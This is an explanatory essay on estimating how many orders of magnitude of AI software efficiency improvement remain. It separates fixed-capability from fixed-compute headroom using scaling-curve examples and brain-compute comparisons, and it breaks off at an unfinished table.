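# Capability-relative and absolute measures of remaining AI software efficiency

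## What it means to say that software efficiency remains

The software efficiency of an AI system is the amount of capability its developer gets from a given amount of computation. It has improved quickly over the past decade as researchers found better algorithms and training data. This improvement cannot continue forever, so forecasting how far AI could advance on existing chips requires an estimate of how much improvement remains. Forecasters usually express this estimate in orders of magnitude, as in "software has about 10 orders of magnitude left". That statement can refer to two different quantities, and distinguishing them requires some background on how people count computation and how capability grows with it.

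### Compute, FLOP and orders of magnitude

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The compute used to build a model is a total in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate in FLOP per second.

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training compute is used once per model, to adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Runtime compute, or inference compute, goes into using the finished model, and it grows with the number of copies running and the time each one spends on a problem. A change that reduces training compute does not necessarily reduce runtime compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that the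 number of copies of a model a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which is separate from the training efficiency that most published estimates track.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs are a factor of 10,000 and 10 OOMs are a factor of ten billion. A threefold gain is about half an OOM. OOMs are useful for tracking gains that compound over years because they can be added instead of multiplied. According to Epoch AI estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), OpenAI used roughly 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train its language model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released about four years later. That is an increase of about 11,000 times, or 4 OOMs, from extra compute alone.

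### What counts as software

In this literature, software means everything that determines how capable an AI system is, except the amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples), scaffolding (ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps) and techniques that let a model reason at length before it answers. Many authors call improvement in software "algorithmic progress". Ho thinks the name is misleading, because better data may account for most of the gain.

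The definition excludes improvements in chips and chip production. A better chip supplies more FLOP for the same money or energy, and a new factory supplies more chips, but both increase compute without changing the software. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of growth, each with its own limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the recent gain in FLOP per dollar at about 1.3 times a year and the gain from algorithms at about 3 times a year.

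### The scaling curve

Suppose a developer trains a series of increasingly large models with the same software, including the same model design and data preparation. Capability rises fairly regularly with training compute, and the scaling curve is the relation between the two for a given set of software. On many measures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability, so the curve is close to a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

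The invented scores below illustrate the arithmetic. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the test score, and the new software is uniformly better than the old.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with old software | Score with new software |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 40 | 50 |
| 10²⁴ | 50 | 60 |
| 10²⁵ | 60 | 70 |
| 10²⁶ | 70 | 80 |

The same software improvement can correctly be described as a reduction in compute or as a gain in score. A developer who only needs a score of 60 can now reach it with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, and one who uses 10²⁵ FLOP now gets a score of 70 instead of 60. On a graph of score against compute, the new line is to the left of the old one and, because the lines slope upwards, also above it.

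Two examples illustrate these effects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If efficiency tripled each year, training it would take only about 1,000 chips two years later. Ho's essay illustrates the other effect by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with the company's much later gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

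What to put on the capability axis is a harder matter than the table suggests, since a real test stops being informative once models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting 179 models and 38 tests to one common scale, on which the original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then wrote the scaling curve as a formula:

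*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope *k* gives the return on extra compute, and *b* gives the quality of the software. With their central value of 0.168 for *k*, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. They found that *b* had been rising by about 0.297 a year among leading models, so a year of software progress adds about 0.3 units at fixed compute. Equivalently, *F* can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, before the loss of compute cancels that year's rise in *b*. These numbers are uncertain because the slope comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the annual compute saving ranges from none to a factor of 50 across the families.

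Another candidate for the axis is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should adopt it as a shared metric, and OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, published its own perplexity record with the argument. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from that record that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. But the record plots perplexity only against release date, and separating the effect of better software from that of larger training runs also requires data on compute.

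### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The horizontal distance between two scaling curves is called the compute-equivalent gain. It is how many times more compute the older software would need to match the newer software's performance. In the invented example it is 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *f*(*C*), where *C* now stands for compute. If the old method uses *C*, the new method reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). The gain is written as a function rather than a single number because it may change with the amount of compute. If the new curve is steeper than the old one, the gap between them widens as training runs get larger, and a gain of 10 in a small experiment could be 100 in a big one.

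Efficiency gains are measured against an older method, called the reference software, and the choice of reference can greatly change the result. Gundlach and his co-authors consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design, a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with an added technique called mixture-of-experts. Measured against an LSTM, an older type of network that scales less well, the efficiency of the series appears to grow by about 63% a year, but measured against a plain Transformer, it stays at a constant factor of 2. The design is the same throughout the series. The apparent growth arises because the developer uses more compute each year, and the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases.

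Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over the reference software, so the developer in the table who trains with 10²⁵ FLOP on the new software has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, physical compute grew about 10,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that training algorithms also improved threefold a year for four years, a further gain of about 80-fold. On that assumption, effective compute grew about 800,000-fold, or just under 6 OOMs, of which software supplied about 2.

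Effective compute is a useful concept, but it relies on an assumption. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) first describes Epoch AI's well-known result as a threefold yearly increase in effective compute from better algorithms, and then, more precisely, as an approximately threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction error. Epoch AI measured that fall. Calling it an increase in effective compute assumes that whatever lets a developer reach an old result with less compute will also let the developer reach a new result with the full compute budget.

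The assumption holds when the lines are parallel, but it fails in the common case of distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, for about 3% of the compute that BERT had required. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But a company whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to produce a better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP, because it has no stronger teacher. Distillation therefore shifts the curve to the left only for results that someone has already reached.

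### Why forecasters want the number

People care about the remaining orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software efficiency mostly because of a possible software intelligence explosion. In this feedback loop, AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, and each improvement makes them better or more numerous researchers, so progress speeds up without new chips. The loop ends when further improvements become too hard to find or none are left.

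Davidson and Houlden begin their model of such an explosion with ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can fully automate AI research. They stipulate that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times the labour. To show how a laboratory might get this much labour, they assume that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A company that runs its models on 10²¹ FLOP per second, with software that gets as much out of each FLOP as a brain does, could then run the equivalent of a million people. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, that is about 1,000 per researcher, close to the stipulated 900.

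From there the model holds compute constant and lets software improve. The pace of improvement depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, and more time when it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden start *r* at a median of 1.2 and lower it linearly as software improves, until it reaches zero at the effective limit, where no further improvement is possible in practice. With these median settings, *r* drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress accelerates for the first 2 OOMs if the limit is 12 OOMs away, or for the first OOM if it is 6 away, and then slows.

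So the number of OOMs remaining determines both how long the acceleration lasts and how high the plateau is. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 6 to 16 remain. Because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they count each OOM as one year of AI progress at that pace. They estimate that an explosion has about a 20% chance of compressing ten such years into one, which would require the limit to be more than 10 OOMs away. They cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many AI systems, each thinking 4 times as fast and considerably more capable. On that guess, a company with 30,000 expert-level systems would end up with 30 million superhuman ones.

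In that picture, AI becomes far more capable on the same chips. But much of the evidence about software progress concerns achieving the same results with less compute, and the room for improvement may not be equally large in both cases. Davidson and Houlden say they mean limits "upwards", with training compute fixed, and add in a footnote that the limits "downwards", with capability fixed, could be much smaller. They use 10²⁸ FLOP as an illustrative figure for training ASARA. Ten OOMs downwards would mean training an equally capable system with 10¹⁸ FLOP, about what a human brain performs in 17 minutes at the rate they assume. Ten OOMs upwards would mean using the full 10²⁸ FLOP to train a system that would require 10³⁸ FLOP with the original software. A claim that 10 OOMs remain could therefore mean either that today's capability could be achieved with a ten-billionth of the compute, or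 that today's compute could achieve what would now take ten billion times more.

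## The two measures defined, and when they agree

Both readings of "10 OOMs remain" compare the same two scaling curves, one for today's software and one for the best possible software, but they measure the distance between the curves at different places. The two readings give the same number if the curves are equally far apart everywhere. Otherwise, one number can be twice the other, or one can be finite and the other infinite.

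### Definitions

Let q be a level of capability. C_now(q) is the training compute, in FLOP, that a developer needs to reach q with present software, and C_best(q) is the compute the same developer would need with the best possible software. "Present software" means the software used as the starting point for the measurement, which may not exist yet. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper, for example, uses the software that a developer will have when first training ASARA.

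C_best(q) is the lowest compute that any possible software design needs for q. The best design might be different at 10²³ FLOP than at 10²⁶. Present software is one of the possible designs, so C_best(q) cannot exceed C_now(q), and headroom cannot be negative.

Suppose a developer has a budget of C₀ and reaches capability q₀ with present software, so that C_now(q₀) = C₀. Fixed-capability headroom is the number of OOMs by which the compute for q₀ could still fall:

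fixed-capability headroom = log₁₀ [C_now(q₀) / C_best(q₀)]

Fixed-compute headroom takes two steps. Find q₁, the capability that the best software reaches with the whole budget C₀. Then work out how much compute present software would need to reach q₁, and divide by the budget:

fixed-compute headroom = log₁₀ [C_now(q₁) / C₀]

Since q₁ is what the best software reaches with C₀, C_best(q₁) equals C₀, and the formula becomes

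fixed-compute headroom = log₁₀ [C_now(q₁) / C_best(q₁)]

This is the formula for fixed-capability headroom with q₁ in place of q₀. On a graph with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, both measures are the horizontal gap between the two curves. Fixed-capability headroom is the gap at today's capability, and fixed-compute headroom is the gap at the higher capability that today's compute could one day achieve.

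Both measures appear on the graph as horizontal distances. The developer is now on the present curve at C₀ and q₀. The distance left from that point to the best curve represents the fixed-capability headroom. Moving straight up from the same point to the best curve gives q₁, and the distance right from there to the present curve represents the fixed-compute headroom.

Compute-equivalent gain, the function *f* that Gundlach and colleagues use to compare two training methods, leads to the same result. If the newer method is the best possible software, fixed-capability headroom is the logarithm of *f* at C₀, and fixed-compute headroom is the logarithm of *f* at C_now(q₁), which may be many OOMs larger than C₀. Gundlach and colleagues could run experiments on both of their methods, but nobody has the curve for the best possible software, so *f* can only be estimated here.

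Researchers already carry out the fixed-compute calculation for ordinary improvements. *SNOO* (2025) presents a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and compares it with a tuned version of the widely used AdamW. The researchers plot prediction error against compute for each optimiser, choose a compute budget, and read off the error that the new optimiser reaches with it. The "compute factor" is how many times that budget AdamW would need to reach the same error. If the best possible software took the new optimiser's place, the logarithm of this factor would be the fixed-compute headroom.

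Neither measure depends on the units of capability. Squaring every test score would change the shape of the curves, but the same amounts of compute would still match each other, so both headrooms would stay the same. The choice of skill does matter, because the best possible software may have a larger advantage in programming than in translation. A forecaster can also express the rise from q₀ to q₁ in another unit, such as an equivalent number of extra AI workers, but that requires further assumptions.

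### Names for the two directions

The oldest pair of names comes from research on competition between AI companies. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether methods that learn from less data would help small companies catch up with companies that have a lot of it. They distinguished an access effect, where a given level of performance takes less data, so more companies can reach it, from a performance effect, where a given dataset yields higher performance. The access effect favours small companies, but the performance effect may favour large ones, since a 5% rise in user engagement brings in more money for a company with more users. They concluded that the intuition that these methods help small companies catch up was only partly correct.

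Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied both terms to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. On their graph of performance against investment, the access effect shifts the curve to the left and the performance effect shifts it upwards. They wanted to know who would get a new capability, and when. In their main example, software and chips keep improving while every developer's spending stays the same. The biggest spender reaches some "Capability X" first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has moved well beyond X. They conclude that governments should watch the largest compute investors most closely, because those investors will usually be the first to find a dangerous capability. They also argue that governments should use the time before it spreads to prepare defences.

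The horizontal axis in that work is investment in dollars. Pilz and colleagues write performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is investment, *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips change *f*ₕ, better algorithms change *f*ₐ, and both changes contribute to the two effects. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This drop of about 2.3 OOMs is an access effect, but only part of it is a software gain. Studying software alone requires putting FLOP on the axis instead of dollars.

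The terms "downwards" and "upwards" came later and had a narrower purpose. In March 2025, a Forethought research note estimated that better software could add about 12 OOMs of effective compute, but its main text did not specify a direction. That August, Davidson and Houlden used the two words to specify which limits they meant when they estimated how far software could go beyond the learning efficiency of the human brain. They chose the upward limits, which suit a simulation in which compute never grows. Lukas Finnveden used the same words when he commented on the Forethought paper that data on the falling cost of GPT-2-level performance cover only the downward direction.

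The two pairs of terms match in direction but describe different things. The access and performance effects are the results of an improvement, and every improvement that shifts the curve has both. The downward and upward limits describe the total of all improvements still to come. Pilz and colleagues also leave the performance effect in units of performance, such as accuracy, while Davidson and Houlden convert the upward limit back into OOMs of compute.

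A more recent term, "catch-up" progress, covers only the fixed-capability direction. It is the yearly fall in the least training compute any model has used to reach a given capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, measures this by tracking the models that set a new minimum. The rate alone doesn't show how far that minimum can eventually fall.

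### Parallel curves

The worked cases below use an invented capability scale on which present software gives q = log₁₀ C. Each case starts with a developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP and therefore gets a capability of 26.

Suppose first that the best possible software gives q = log₁₀ C + 4. It needs 10²² FLOP to reach q = 26, 4 OOMs less than the developer uses now. With the full 10²⁶ FLOP it reaches q = 30, for which present software would need 10³⁰ FLOP, 4 OOMs more than the budget. The two headrooms are equal, and would be for any other budget.

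This happens whenever the curves are the same horizontal distance apart at both capabilities, even if they are not straight. They will be if better software multiplies the value of each FLOP by the same factor at every scale. This corresponds to one of three models of data efficiency that Tucker and colleagues set out. If *f*(*d*) is the performance that a system gets from *d* examples, the improved system gets *f*(*a* × *d*) for some constant *a*, as though its dataset were *a* times as large. Their examples of such improvements include better sensors and letting the system pick the examples it will learn most from.

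Ho and colleagues make the same assumption about compute in their main estimate of software progress. In their formula for the scaling curve, progress raises the constant *b* but never changes the slope *k*, so a year of progress adds the same amount of capability to a small training run as to a large one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that individual techniques more often raise the constant than change the slope. But the best possible software would combine every technique that anyone could find, and a few that change the slope would be enough to make the curves non-parallel.

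### Curves with different slopes

Now suppose the best possible software gives q = 2 log₁₀ C − 20, so each tenfold increase in compute adds two units of capability instead of one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Capability with present software | Capability with best software |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 23 | 26 |
| 10²⁶ | 26 | 32 |
| 10²⁹ | 29 | 38 |
| 10³² | 32 | 44 |

The best software reaches a capability of 26 with 10²³ FLOP, while present software needs 10²⁶, so fixed-capability headroom is 3 OOMs. With 10²⁶ FLOP, the best software reaches 32, which would take present software 10³² FLOP, so fixed-compute headroom is 6 OOMs. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about the software even if one wrote "3 OOMs remain" and the other wrote "6 OOMs remain".

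The ratio between the two numbers follows from the slopes. At the developer's budget, the best curve is above the present curve by q₁ − q₀, which is 6 units here. Call this rise V. Starting from the point at C₀ and q₁, a developer with the best software who is content with q₀ can move down the best curve until capability has fallen by V. If the slope of that curve is s_best units per OOM, this saves V / s_best OOMs, which is the fixed-capability headroom. A developer with present software who wants q₁ has to move up the present curve until capability has risen by V, and if its slope is s_now this costs V / s_now OOMs, which is the fixed-compute headroom. Dividing one by the other gives

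fixed-compute headroom = fixed-capability headroom × (s_best / s_now)

In the example V is 6 and the slopes are 2 and 1, which gives 3 OOMs and 6 OOMs as before. For curves that bend, the rule still holds exactly if each slope is the curve's average between q₀ and q₁.

So someone who believes that the upward limit is 10 OOMs away and the downward limit only 5 is implicitly claiming that the best curve is, on average, twice as steep as the present one over that range. This is a much stronger claim than that better software exists.

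When the slopes differ, the budget matters too. With 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the same pair of curves gives headrooms of 4 and 8 OOMs, even though the software is unchanged. Ho and colleagues write in an appendix that if progress has been changing *k* as well as *b*, the compute saving will differ between capability levels, and the extra capability at a fixed budget may be much greater for large budgets than for small ones. They suggest looking for direct evidence of how much capability has risen at fixed budgets of several sizes.

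Fixed-compute headroom can also be the smaller of the two. Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that a software change could make the line less steep, which would put the ratio of slopes below 1. Another of the models from Tucker and colleagues also makes fixed-compute headroom smaller. It describes transfer learning, in which a system learns from a related dataset before the main task. They represent this as a fixed number of extra examples *c*, so that performance becomes *f*(*d* + *c*). Say a developer has 1,000,000 examples and the related dataset is worth another 900,000. To match the old performance, the developer now needs only 100,000 examples, a saving of 1 OOM. Using all 1,000,000 gives the performance that 1,900,000 would have given before, a gain of less than 0.3 OOMs. Because *c* is fixed, it helps less the more data a developer already has.

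Different slopes also complicate adding up OOMs over time. Suppose that software improves in two stages and that the intermediate version gives q = 1.5 log₁₀ C − 10. With 10²⁶ FLOP it reaches 29, for which the original software would need 10²⁹ FLOP, so the first stage counts as 3 OOMs at fixed compute. The second stage raises q from 29 to 32. The intermediate software would need 10²⁸ FLOP to reach 32, so this stage counts as 2 OOMs. The total is 5, whereas the direct comparison between the original and the best software gave 6, because the reference software changed halfway. Unless the curves are parallel, a forecaster who adds up yearly gains, each measured against the previous year's software, can therefore get a different total from one who measures everything against the original software.

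### Ceilings and floors

In the cases so far, present software could match the best software if given enough compute, but this may not always be possible. Suppose the best software again has a capability of 2 log₁₀ C − 20, but present software levels off at 29 however much compute a developer adds. Fixed-capability headroom is still 3 OOMs, since both kinds of software can reach 26. With 10²⁶ FLOP the best software still reaches 32, but present software cannot reach 32 with any amount of compute. C_now(32) therefore does not exist, and one can call the fixed-compute headroom infinite or undefined.

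Pilz and colleagues cite one reason a curve might level off. Hestness and co-authors proposed in 2017 that a given model design with a given training set eventually reaches an irreducible error, because it has extracted everything in the data that bears on the task. They found this only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were still far from it. But both the design and the data count as software here, so software with a better design or better data could keep improving after the old curve went flat. The curves in *SNOO* also allow for such a limit, since the formula for prediction error includes a constant that remains however large the budget becomes. If a new method's error fell below the old method's constant, the compute factor would have no finite value.

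A ceiling can distort the number even when it is slightly above q₁. Suppose present software again starts at a capability of 26 at 10²⁶ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute closes about a fifth of the remaining gap to its ceiling. The best software is the same throughout, with a capability of 32 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Ceiling of present software | Fixed-capability headroom | Fixed-compute headroom |
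|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3 OOMs | 8.5 OOMs |
| 32.1 | 3 OOMs | 17.9 OOMs |
| 32 or lower | 3 OOMs | infinite |

Lowering the ceiling from 33 to 32.1 more than doubles the fixed-compute figure. Nobody knows the ceiling of present software that precisely, or whether it has one. A very large fixed-compute headroom may therefore reflect the weakness of present software at enormous scales more than the strength of the best software. In that case, describing what a system at level q₁ could do is more informative.

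The situation is different when the task itself has a ceiling that no software can exceed. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so they have almost no room to improve. Pilz and colleagues say that such a ceiling dampens the performance effect but leaves the access effect unchanged, so developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders. This is true when gains are measured in units of performance, but not necessarily when they are measured in OOMs. Suppose a task has a ceiling of 33 for all software, each tenfold increase in compute again covers about a fifth of the remaining distance, and the best software is 1,000 times as efficient as present software at every scale. Both headrooms are then 3 OOMs for every budget. A developer at 26 would rise to 29.5, while one at 32.8 would rise only to 32.9. Present software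 would need 1,000 times the compute to make either advance, so the OOM figure is the same even though the second advance is worth little.

A minimum amount of compute, by contrast, limits only the fixed-capability measure. Davidson and Houlden give an extreme example in a footnote to the Forethought paper. Nobody could train AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) with the compute of a single forward pass of GPT-4, because learning takes some computation, however clever the method. A forward pass is the calculation that produces one word or part of a word.

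Suppose again that the curves are parallel and the best software is 8 OOMs more efficient than present software, except that no software can learn enough to be useful below 10²² FLOP. Without this minimum, the best software would reach a capability of 26 with 10¹⁸ FLOP. With it, the best software needs 10²² FLOP, compared with 10²⁶ for present software, so fixed-capability headroom is 4 OOMs instead of 8. The minimum doesn't affect a developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The best software takes that developer to 34, which present software would need 10³⁴ FLOP to reach, so fixed-compute headroom is still 8 OOMs.

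If C_min is the least compute with which any software could reach q₀, fixed-capability headroom cannot exceed log₁₀ (C₀ / C_min). For an ASARA that first takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a minimum of 10²⁰ FLOP would cap this headroom at 8 OOMs, however much algorithms or data improve. The same minimum would not limit how capable a system trained with the full 10²⁸ FLOP could become. Davidson and Houlden can therefore expect much less room to reduce compute at fixed capability than to raise capability at fixed compute, but how much less depends on the minimum for human-level AI.

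## Headroom at a fixed capability: how little compute human-level AI could need

Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to train a human-level AI, but we can compare a training run's compute with an estimate of how much computation a human brain does as a person develops human-level abilities. Davidson and Houlden make this comparison in their Forethought paper and credit the argument to the researcher Carl Shulman.

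### Thirty years of learning, counted in FLOP

A brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 30 years, long enough to become an expert in something, is about 10⁹ seconds. So a 30-year-old's brain has performed the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which was enough for everything that person has learned.

OpenAI passed the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026) estimates that training GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 took about eight times as much. Neither model could do a human expert's job, so either their software got much less out of each FLOP of training than a brain does, or the 10²⁴ estimate is too low.

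Davidson and Houlden assume that training ASARA, an AI that can fully automate AI research, will take 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, so ASARA's training would be 4 OOMs less efficient. They call this "a very toy calculation" and widen the estimate to between 2 and 6 OOMs. This is headroom at a fixed capability, because it compares two amounts of compute to reach the same capability. They then add it to the gains they expect beyond human learning, which they measure at fixed compute. The sum is exact only if the scaling curves are parallel.

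Davidson and Houlden also assume that, when ASARA and the human expert work, a FLOP is on average equally useful for AI research in either one. They chose this assumption because it fits their definition of ASARA. The comparison requires it because developers can trade training compute for running compute. Training a small model for longer uses more compute at first but saves compute every time the model runs. If ASARA could do an expert's work on 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundredth of what the brain uses, then some of its 10²⁸ training FLOP would have gone toward reducing the compute it needs to run, and the figure of 4 OOMs would overstate how inefficiently it learns.

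There is a little evidence on this assumption. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compared GPT-3 with the parts of the brain that handle language and general concepts, which he takes to be a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, those parts would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP on a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. He estimated that the equivalent step in GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. A reader who redid the calculation got about 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and judged the two about equal. So for language the assumption may be right to within a factor of ten or so, provided that GPT-3 gets as much done in one step as a person does in one thought, which nobody has a way to check.

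### How much a brain computes

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is based on Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long report that consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

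A second method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up the compute required to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound. The last starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange, but Carlsmith had not vetted those estimates. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that neuroscience has no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

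The table shows how this uncertainty affects the gap. Its last three columns give the gap, in OOMs, between a lifetime of human learning and a training run of the stated size.

| Brain (FLOP per second) | 30 years of learning (FLOP) | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 10²⁸ FLOP | Run of 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Carlsmith's range alone produces Davidson and Houlden's 2 to 6 OOMs if ASARA's training is fixed at exactly 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden's range is therefore somewhat narrow, because they meant it to cover uncertainty about the training run as well. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning would take 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times as much as ASARA's training, and the brain would be no evidence that anyone could train ASARA with less compute.

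### A lower bound on the headroom

If a brain can learn to expert level with 10²⁴ FLOP, the best possible software needs at most that much, and a developer who starts from 10²⁸ FLOP has at least 4 OOMs of fixed-capability headroom. The headroom could be much larger, since evolution did not select for learning AI research with as little compute as possible. Carlsmith makes the same point about the compute needed to run a system, as opposed to training it. His methods identify budgets that are big enough, but the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

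One objection is that the 10²⁴ FLOP leave out the hundreds of millions of years that evolution spent on the design of the brain. But the usual figure for an AI model has a similar gap. Epoch AI's training compute figures cover only the final run that produces a model, not the experiments that led up to it. Under the definitions used here, both the experiments and evolution's work went into the software, so the question is whether AI researchers can find software as good as the brain's. Davidson and Houlden observe that the brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome, which caps it at about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Byrnes thinks that a small team could work out the parts that matter by trial and error. Others compare the brain's inherited machinery to the product of millions of lifetimes of training. If they are right, the 4 OOMs may exist in principle but be out of reach in practice.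 Davidson and Houlden instead expect the effective limit to be well beyond the efficiency of human learning.

The other objection concerns hardware. Evolution shaped the brain's design and its cells together, whereas AI developers have to write software for the chips they have. A reply to Byrnes's essay estimates how much this matters. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers, but the brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that most possible connections don't exist. To imitate it, the chip would have to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those too. The reply assumes 10¹⁵ connections, mostly zeros, updated 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, compared with Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain. Running at this rate for thirty years takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which reduces the lower bound on headroom, measured from 10²⁸ FLOP, to 2 OOMs.

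Byrnes replies that AI doesn't have to imitate the brain's wiring. GPT-3 runs on ordinary chips and, by his rough estimate, does at least as much with each FLOP as the brain's language areas. That is a fair reply about running a model. For learning, the same exchange includes a narrower comparison: the brain's language areas use 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP over a lifetime, while GPT-3, which is 2020 software, used 3 × 10²³, or 1.5 to 2.5 OOMs more. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than any person hears or reads. So the brain's advantage in compute may be smaller than its advantage in data, and 4 OOMs looks less like a safe minimum than the argument alone suggests.

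### How low the floor could be

Running human-level AI must take some minimum amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden note that a basic calculator will never match the thinking of a top human expert, but people disagree about how far above a calculator the minimum lies. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who thinks a superintelligence could probably get human-level thought at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. One critic answered that even a few operations on each pixel of a live video feed would exceed the chip's speed. Byrnes adds that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems to him too little to hold the knowledge such a system would need.

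Davidson and Houlden's extreme case for training is a compute budget of one GPT-4 forward pass. They don't give a number, but a rough estimate is easy. A forward pass takes about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's count, but unofficial estimates go up to about 1.8 trillion, and the model may use only some of them for any one word. The pass therefore takes between 3.5 × 10¹¹ and 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP, or about 10¹². Starting from 10²⁸ FLOP, a floor of 10¹² FLOP limits the headroom to 16 OOMs.

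That cap excludes very little. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs 10¹² FLOP in a thousandth of a second, and no one expects a machine to acquire an expert's knowledge with so little compute. A more realistic floor has to include the compute needed to process the experience a system learns from. This requires running the system, usually a great many times. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

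Suppose a human-level system runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and must go through some minimum amount of experience once, at human speed. The amounts of experience in the middle rows below are invented.

| Least experience that suffices | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap on headroom from 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
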